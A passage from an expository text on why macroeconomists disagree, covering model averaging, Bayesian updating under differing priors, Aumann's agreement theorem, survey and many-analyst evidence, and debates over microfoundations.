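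A bank that refuses to assign probabilities can instead minimise its worst-case loss. In the example it would again choose the compromise. Keith Kuester and Wieland tried this with four models of the euro area and found that average performance fell only moderately. But the resulting policy depended heavily on whichever model had the highest losses, so one bad model in the set could determine the policy.

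### How much agreement is worth

In 2010 Wieland described most of the database's models as New Keynesian, with rational expectations and slow-moving prices or wages. Some entries are variants of others. The database counted three versions of FRB/US separately, and the eight models in its latest release come from six papers. Agreement among such similar models could therefore reflect a shared mistake.

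Averaging many models helps much less when their errors are correlated. Under the standard formula, the average of n models whose errors have equal variance and pairwise correlation r is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, 38 models are equivalent to 1.95 independent ones and 169 to 1.99. Nobody knows the actual correlation, but more models of the same type clearly add little information.

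Biologists had this argument earlier. Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that a result common to several false models probably does not depend on what is false in each. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1993 that agreement among models is not evidence about the world unless one of them is known to be true. In 2010 the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended a more modest claim for economics. They argued that economists often add assumptions only to make a model solvable, and that if a result survives when these change, economists have more reason to attribute it to the assumptions they have evidence for.

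The models in Coenen and co-authors' fiscal comparison differ in many details, so their agreement makes it unlikely that the large multipliers come from a quirk of one institution's model. But they all have sticky prices or wages, and Nakamura and Steinsson point out that in a model with flexible prices the multiplier is small whatever the central bank does. The agreement therefore does not support sticky prices; that support has to come from other evidence, such as the measured effect of monetary shocks on output.

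The way economists built the models helps explain the agreement that surprised Taylor and Wieland. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans chose their parameters to match the measured response to a monetary shock, and the other two models were fitted to much the same American history. Caravello and colleagues' four models agreed about short-lived rate changes for the same reason, but gave different advice about 2021.

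Supporters of comparison can answer that the solution is to include a wider range of models. Wieland has asked for competing approaches from the start, and the database already has a few models in which people hardly look ahead. Andrew Levin and John Williams showed in 2003 that such models matter, because rules designed for forward-looking models could perform very poorly in a backward-looking one, where a promise about future interest rates has no effect today. When they considered both types together, they could find a rule that worked acceptably in every model only if the central bank cared about output as well as inflation.

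## Disagreement: why economists with the same data do not converge

A central bank can look for a policy that works tolerably in several models, but economists who favour different models often disagree for decades. Even though they read the same journals and use the same statistics, their disagreement need not mean that anyone is reasoning badly.

Suppose one economist gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a model and another gives 9 to 1 against it. They then see evidence that is five times as probable if the model is right as if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies the odds in favour of the model by five. The first economist's odds go from 9 to 1 up to 45 to 1, which raises the probability from 90 to 98 percent. The second's odds of 1 to 9 become 5 to 9, which raises the probability from 10 to 36 percent. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but they are still 62 percentage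 points apart.

A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the sceptic's confidence to 74 percent, and a third would raise it to 93 percent. Macroeconomists seldom get three such pieces of evidence on one question. Even the unusually clear disinflation after 2022 favoured the soft-landing forecast by either 80 to 1 or 7 to 1, depending on how accurate such forecasts usually are. Someone who began with 10 percent confidence in that forecast should have ended at 90 percent with the 80 to 1 ratio and 44 percent with the 7 to 1 ratio.

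Economists who start out equally unsure about a model may also disagree about how strong the evidence is. One example is the finding that hours worked fall after a technology improvement. Suppose that if the statistical method works, the probability of this finding is 80 percent with sticky prices and 20 percent with flexible ones, and that if the method does not work, the probability is 50 percent with both. An economist who starts with 50 percent confidence in sticky prices should move to 77 percent if she is 90 percent sure of the method, but only to 53 percent if she is 10 percent sure.

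### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, rational people cannot agree to disagree. Suppose two people start with the same prior probabilities and then receive different information. If their revised probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on.

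To prove this, let A be the event, and let M be everything that is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's private information divides M into smaller possibilities, called cells. If it is common knowledge that this person's probability for A is q₁, it must be q₁ in every cell of M. Averaging over the cells gives P(A | M) = q₁. The same reasoning for the second person gives P(A | M) = q₂. Both use the same prior P, so q₁ = q₂.

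Two economists could reach agreement by sharing their estimates. Suppose both think a slump is equally likely to have come from demand or from supply. One then sees a bank's lending records, which are four times as probable if the cause was demand, and raises the probability of demand from 50 to 80 percent. The other sees a survey of firms that is twice as probable if the cause was supply, and lowers the probability of demand from 50 to 33 percent. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. If the two sources are independent, the combined odds of demand are 4 × ½, or 2 to 1, and both settle on 67 percent.

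Macroeconomists do not meet the conditions of the theorem. The two economists at 98 and 36 percent have seen the same evidence but started with different priors, so neither learns anything about the model from the other's figure. Their probabilities are usually not common knowledge either. Economists rarely publish probabilities for their models, and one who defends a model at a seminar may be 60 percent sure of it or 95 percent, so the audience can't tell how much evidence lies behind the defence.

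It is harder to say whether different priors are reasonable. The economist John Harsanyi held that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. On this view, a prior reflects either earlier evidence, which economists can share, or an accident such as where someone studied. An economist who would have started at 9 to 1 against the model had they trained in a different department has some reason to be less confident. If both economists had started at even odds, they would both have reached 83 percent after seeing the evidence.

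Nobody has found a neutral prior, and economists also have to judge which assumptions are plausible before they see the data. Different priors can therefore explain a lasting disagreement and excuse some of it, but they are a poor reason for either economist to be 98 percent sure.

### Models in people's heads

Economists usually attribute differences in forecasts to differences in information. *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy* (Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues, 2021) tested whether disagreement remains when everyone has the same information. The study surveyed about 6,500 American households and 1,500 experts, who ranged from authors at leading macroeconomics conferences to economists at private banks.

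Respondents predicted unemployment and inflation twice, first with no shock and then after one of four shocks:

- an oil price that is $30 higher for a year because of production problems in the Middle East
- a half-point rise in the Federal Reserve's interest rate
- a large new defence programme
- a one-point rise in income tax for a year

Andre and colleagues gave every respondent the latest unemployment and inflation figures and told them that policymakers were not responding to news about the economy. The difference between a respondent's two predictions therefore shows what that person thinks the shock does. The table gives the results for the interest-rate rise.

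| Predicted effect of the rate rise | Experts | Households |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rises | 72% | 51% |
| Unemployment does not change | 12% | 16% |
| Unemployment falls | 15% | 33% |
| Inflation rises | 19% | 57% |
| Inflation falls | 72% | 30% |

More than a quarter of the experts did not expect a rate rise to increase unemployment. Some of these answers may be careless, since the median expert in the first wave spent only five minutes on the survey. But the 19 percent who expected higher inflation had a possible reason, because many VARs show prices rising for a while after an unexpected rate increase.

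Andre and colleagues also asked people what had come to mind. Households were more likely to think that firms would pass on higher borrowing costs, while experts thought of textbook effects on spending and investment. When the researchers drew some households' attention to the effects on demand, those households predicted lower inflation. People who had lived through the oil crisis of the 1970s thought more about rising costs when they considered the oil shock, and predicted larger effects. Some people therefore seem to have no fixed model of the economy and to work one out when asked.

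These answers conflict with most New Keynesian models, in which households understand that a rate rise lowers inflation, and their expectations help to bring it down. If most households expect the opposite, that part of the mechanism may be weak. Mistaken beliefs about how the economy works also lead people to demand counterproductive policies, according to the review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026).

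Respondents in the survey knew which shock had occurred, but in real life they have to infer it. Morley, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Disagreement over the Nature of Macroeconomic Shocks*, studied how professional forecasters do this, using an American survey for 1981 to 2021. They compared each forecaster's prediction for the current quarter with the same person's prediction for it three months earlier. Suppose a forecaster had expected 2 percent inflation and 3 percent growth, and now expects 3 percent inflation and 2 percent growth. The two forecasts have moved in opposite directions, so Morley and colleagues infer that the forecaster sees a supply shock. If the new growth forecast had been 4 percent, they would have inferred a demand shock.

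In recessions, forecasters disagreed less about the type of shock, although their numerical forecasts were further apart. Morley and colleagues suggest that large shocks make the size of future changes harder to predict but the type of shock easier to recognise. Forecasters who disagreed with the majority about the type of shock predicted current inflation less accurately. This result probably holds partly by construction, because someone who revises an inflation forecast in the wrong direction will often disagree with the majority and make a larger error.

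### Many teams, one data set

Keynes asked whether seventy statisticians would get identical results from the same data, and a recent experiment provides an answer. In it, 146 researchers used the same large public survey to estimate how much an American programme that protects from deportation some people who arrived illegally as children raised the chance of working full-time.

The researchers did this three times. In the first round, they could choose their own methods. In the second, the organisers specified which people to compare. In the third, the organisers also supplied a cleaned data set. The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points.

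| | Free choice | Specified comparison | Cleaned data as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | −5 | −39 | −81 |
| 25th percentile | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Median | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 75th percentile | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Highest estimate | 66 | 85 | 65 |
| Share of estimates that were statistically significant | 78% | 60% | 64% |

Most researchers found a small positive effect, but their estimates varied much more than the margins of error implied. In the first round, the median standard error was 0.7 points, while the middle half of the estimates covered 3.7 points. If the estimates followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 2.7 points. Someone who read only one of the studies would therefore have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

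Telling researchers which comparison to make did not bring their estimates closer together, partly because they applied the same instructions differently. In the second round, everyone should have had the organisers' sample of about 17,400 people, but the middle half of the researchers used between 19,000 and 48,000. Once the organisers supplied the data, the middle half of the estimates covered a narrower range, but the extreme estimates remained, and the fall in overall variance was not statistically significant. Peer review and the researchers' experience made no consistent difference.

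Data cleaning is less of a problem for macroeconomists because statistical agencies publish finished series. But macroeconomists have far fewer observations, so a single choice can determine the result, as it did for the response of hours worked to a technology improvement and for the share of recent inflation that Lansing attributed to demand.

One possible reason is that researchers choose methods that give the answers they want. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) examines an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams gave their views on immigration policy, then used the same data to estimate whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. According to the working paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, the teams estimated 1,253 models, with results from strongly negative to strongly positive.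 Teams in favour of immigration found more positive effects, and teams with strong views on either side used methods that the other participants rated lower.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reanalysed the data and traced the link with ideology to a coding error. The link was no longer statistically significant after they corrected the error. It also disappeared when they used the same methods as an earlier paper on the experiment. This leaves little evidence that ideology affected the results, though it doesn't prove that it had no effect. The wide spread of results is not in dispute, so researchers can reach opposite answers without any political motive.

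### Values and estimates

Economists who agree about how the economy works may also disagree about policy because they want different things from it. Suppose two central bankers agree that permanently lowering inflation by one point would add 1.5 point-years of unemployment, where a point-year is one extra percentage point of unemployment for one year. One thinks lower inflation is worth accepting 2 point-years and votes for it, while the other thinks it is worth accepting only 1 and votes against it.

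In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that most disagreements about policy come from different predictions, so economists could resolve them by improving their predictions. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) tested this in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* by surveying 65 labour economists and 69 public finance economists at leading American universities. The economists rated their support for policies in their own field from 0 to 100, gave their best estimates of relevant parameters, and answered four questions about values, such as how they weighed equality against efficiency.

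The economists disagreed widely. Their ratings typically had a standard deviation of about 29, the same as if they had picked numbers at random between 0 and 100. A higher petrol tax was the only one of 13 proposals on which at least three-quarters of them took the same side.

The table shows the typical strength of the correlation between each pair of answers.

| Correlation between | Labour economists | Public finance economists |
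|---|---|---|
| Values and policy views | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Parameter estimates and policy views | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Values and parameter estimates | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The minimum wage is the clearest case. Labour economists' estimates of how many teenagers would lose their jobs explained 2.5 percent of the variation in their support for raising it, while their values explained 51 percent. But estimates mattered more for some other policies, such as state funding of schools. Economists' estimates of its effect on test scores explained 24 percent of the variation in their support for it, and their values explained 11 percent.

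Fuchs and colleagues probably understate the role of estimates. If support for a policy depended equally on ten unrelated parameters and nothing else, its correlation with each would be only 0.32. Respondents also interpreted some questions differently, which weakens the correlations further. Someone who believes redistribution is very costly may place a low value on equality for that reason, so the answers about values may partly reflect beliefs about facts. The survey did not cover macroeconomists.

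Many economists gave ranges that they were 95 percent sure contained the true parameter but that left out the average of their colleagues' best estimates. Such overconfidence probably occurs in any field, and it slows learning. Suppose two economists estimate a government spending multiplier at 0.5 and 1.5, and a new study finds 1.0 with a standard error of 0.2. If each claims a standard error of 0.1 for their own estimate, they should move only to 0.6 and 1.4. If they admit to 0.4, they should move to 0.9 and 1.1.

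In *Biases in fiscal multiplier estimates*, Asatryan, Havlik and colleagues (2020) looked for signs that economists' values affect their estimates in macroeconomics. They used 2,283 estimates of the fiscal multiplier from more than a hundred studies. The estimates averaged 0.85, but 90 percent of them fell between −0.19 and 2.27. Their size was related to the researchers' national background and views on economic policy, even after Asatryan and colleagues controlled for the type of model. The relationship largely disappeared for teams with members from different countries, perhaps because co-authors check each other's assumptions.

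Asatryan and colleagues caution that national background goes along with many other differences between researchers, and that an economist may choose a method for innocent reasons that happen to match a political view. But controlling for the choice of model could hide some of the influence of values, since values may affect that choice. They found no sign that journals favoured particular results and only weak evidence that sources of funding mattered.

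Other evidence shows much more agreement. In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl studied a panel of prominent economists that the University of Chicago's business school regularly surveys. They found broad consensus, especially on questions with a large research literature. They attributed the remaining differences to individual opinions and found no division into liberal and conservative camps.

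The kind of question may explain part of the contrast. Fuchs and colleagues describe a 1992 survey in which 464 economists largely agreed overall but disagreed strongly on the seven questions about what the government *should* do. Fuchs found the same pattern among health economists.

### Professional norms

Economists also disagree about what counts as an acceptable model. Since the 1990s, most leading journals have expected macroeconomic models to have microfoundations, meaning that they start from households and firms that optimise over time. Economists apply this requirement before they ask how well a model fits the data.

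Olivier Blanchard has defended the requirement while calling existing DSGE models "seriously flawed". Lehtinen, in *Core models in macroeconomics*, asks how the basic modelling choices can be obviously right if the result is so flawed. Lehtinen also notes that economists use the term "core model" in at least nine senses, from a benchmark to a model simple enough to teach graduate students. Several of these senses give practical reasons for having a core model, but those reasons don't bear on whether it is accurate.

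The best defence of a shared framework is that it helps economists find out why they disagree. Patrick Kehoe and two co-authors argued in 2018 that when two economists express their views as complete quantitative models, others can identify the parameter or mechanism behind their different conclusions and check it against data. Fabio Ghironi made a similar case for using DSGE models as a benchmark. If a different kind of model gives the same answer, economists can be more confident in that answer, and if it doesn't, they have a new question to study.

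The 2022 debate about unemployment supports part of this argument. Both sides used the same matching function, so Benigno and Eggertsson could trace most of the dispute to a single exponent. But the two sides had to share only a hiring equation, and neither had to derive household spending from lifetime optimisation. Lehtinen also doubts that Kehoe and co-authors are defending a neutral language. Their rule allows only DSGE models to compete, which limits the evidence to a few data series. Critics object to this restriction.

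One of these critics, Fair (2009), complains in *Has Macro Progressed?* that careful work with data is "largely missing" from modern macroeconomics. In his experience, explaining American output takes at least nine categories of spending, including three kinds of consumption and three of investment. He also divides the labour force into three groups and links income to the financial accounts, so that each sector's savings add up. The Smets–Wouters model, by contrast, uses seven data series in total.

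Fair still builds models by the older Cowles method, which uses theory to choose the variables in each equation. Modern macroeconomists instead try to estimate the parameters of the optimisation problem. Fair's models use past values to represent expectations, which leaves them open to the Lucas critique, but he thinks other changes, such as an ageing population, may disturb the equations more.

A single standard can also leave the profession unprepared. Simon Wren-Lewis has argued that if journals had welcomed other kinds of models, economists would have developed ones with a detailed role for banks before 2008. Jean-Claude Trichet, who headed the European Central Bank during the crisis, said the bank had to rely on history because the theory was of little help. Nobody can know what the neglected models would have contained. But central banks use several incompatible models, which weakens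 the claim that policy work requires a single framework.

In *Why Do Macroeconomists Disagree?*, published in The Fiscal Times seven years after the financial crisis began, a columnist wrote that economists still could not agree on what caused the crisis. The columnist blamed data that rarely settle questions, economists who ignore clear evidence for ideological reasons, and a profession that seldom penalises them.

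### Convergence without a verdict

Macroeconomists have nevertheless converged in some ways. Fair quotes Michael Woodford, a leading New Keynesian, who wrote in 2009 that views had converged and that economists now widely agreed on using models with "coherent intertemporal general-equilibrium foundations". Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan, from the RBC tradition, wrote in the same year that the two camps looked alike from a distance. Fair accepts that views converged but doubts that this improved anyone's understanding of the economy.

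Chatelain and Ralf (2018), in *Publish and Perish*, argue that economists reached it by tacit agreement, without settling their disputes with evidence. They list four approaches that flourished in the 1980s and had disappeared from mainstream research a generation later:

- monetarism
- RBC theory, with its claim that monetary policy is ineffective
- models in which fixed prices leave some buyers or sellers unable to trade as much as they want
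- models that did not derive saving from optimisation over time

In their account, a few leaders of the RBC and New Keynesian groups struck a bargain between 1992 and 1997. The RBC side accepted that only some firms can change their prices at any given time. The New Keynesian side accepted persistent productivity shocks, including negative ones. Each group had refused the other's assumption for ten to fifteen years. The leaders also agreed that models must assume households save optimally, and this became compulsory for everyone else.

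Chatelain and Ralf offer other explanations for the losers' decline. The fixed-price approach was mainly French and Belgian and had no supporters in the United States. Central banks, which employ many macroeconomists, would have had little use for staff who could only show that monetary policy did not matter. They also suggest that successful theories tend to have many parameters, because these give researchers material for many papers and make the theory hard to refute.

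This account fits some of the history better than the rest. The velocity of money, meaning how often each dollar is spent in a year, became unstable, which gave economists an empirical reason to drop monetarism's rules for money growth, as Chatelain and Ralf themselves mention. Evidence that monetary policy affects output, including the Volcker disinflation, also gave RBC economists a good reason to accept sticky prices. Optimal saving supports the account better. The basic representative household would spend almost none of a stimulus cheque at once, yet it remained standard long after economists had evidence that actual households spend much more.

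Chatelain and Ralf also claim that no data can settle whether people have rational expectations or extrapolate from the past, because models of both kinds can imply the same behaviour of output, inflation and interest rates. Like Sargent's theorem, this claim holds only for those series under a single policy.

Economists have agreed more about how to build a model than about what happened in the economy. Two economists can use New Keynesian models and still blame the inflation of 2021 on different causes.

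### What more data would change

More data would reduce the effect of different priors if the models make different predictions and the economists agree on what those predictions are. Suppose one model's typical forecast errors are 2 percent smaller than its rival's. The better model then gains about 0.02 log points a quarter. An economist who starts by giving it a 10 percent chance would need, on average, 257 quarters of data, or 64 years, to become 95 percent sure of it. If the models are observationally equivalent, the gain is zero and the economist will never change position. A policy change or a new kind of evidence, such as a survey, could speed up learning a great deal.

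Disagreement about the latest shock should shrink fastest, because forecasters soon get more data for that quarter. Experts' ideas about how shocks affect the economy will probably change more slowly. Andre and colleagues found that experts tend to recall textbook models, so new findings may have little influence until they reach the textbooks.

A larger sample would do little to reduce the differences caused by analysts' choices. Researchers in the immigration-programme experiment had access to millions of survey responses, and their estimates still differed. More data reduces each study's standard error, so the remaining differences between studies would look even more statistically significant. Economists could learn more by publishing results for every reasonable combination of choices, or by agreeing on the method before they see the data.

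Economists cannot use data to settle whether a model needs microfoundations as long as one side rejects in advance the models that the other wants to compare. They would first have to agree on a test that applies to models with and without microfoundations, such as how well each predicts the measured effects of a policy.

Data alone cannot settle a difference in values either, but they can make it irrelevant to a decision. The two central bankers disagreed because one would accept up to 2 point-years of unemployment to lower inflation and the other would accept only 1, while the estimated increase was 1.5. If better evidence showed that lowering inflation would add only half a point-year, both would vote for it.
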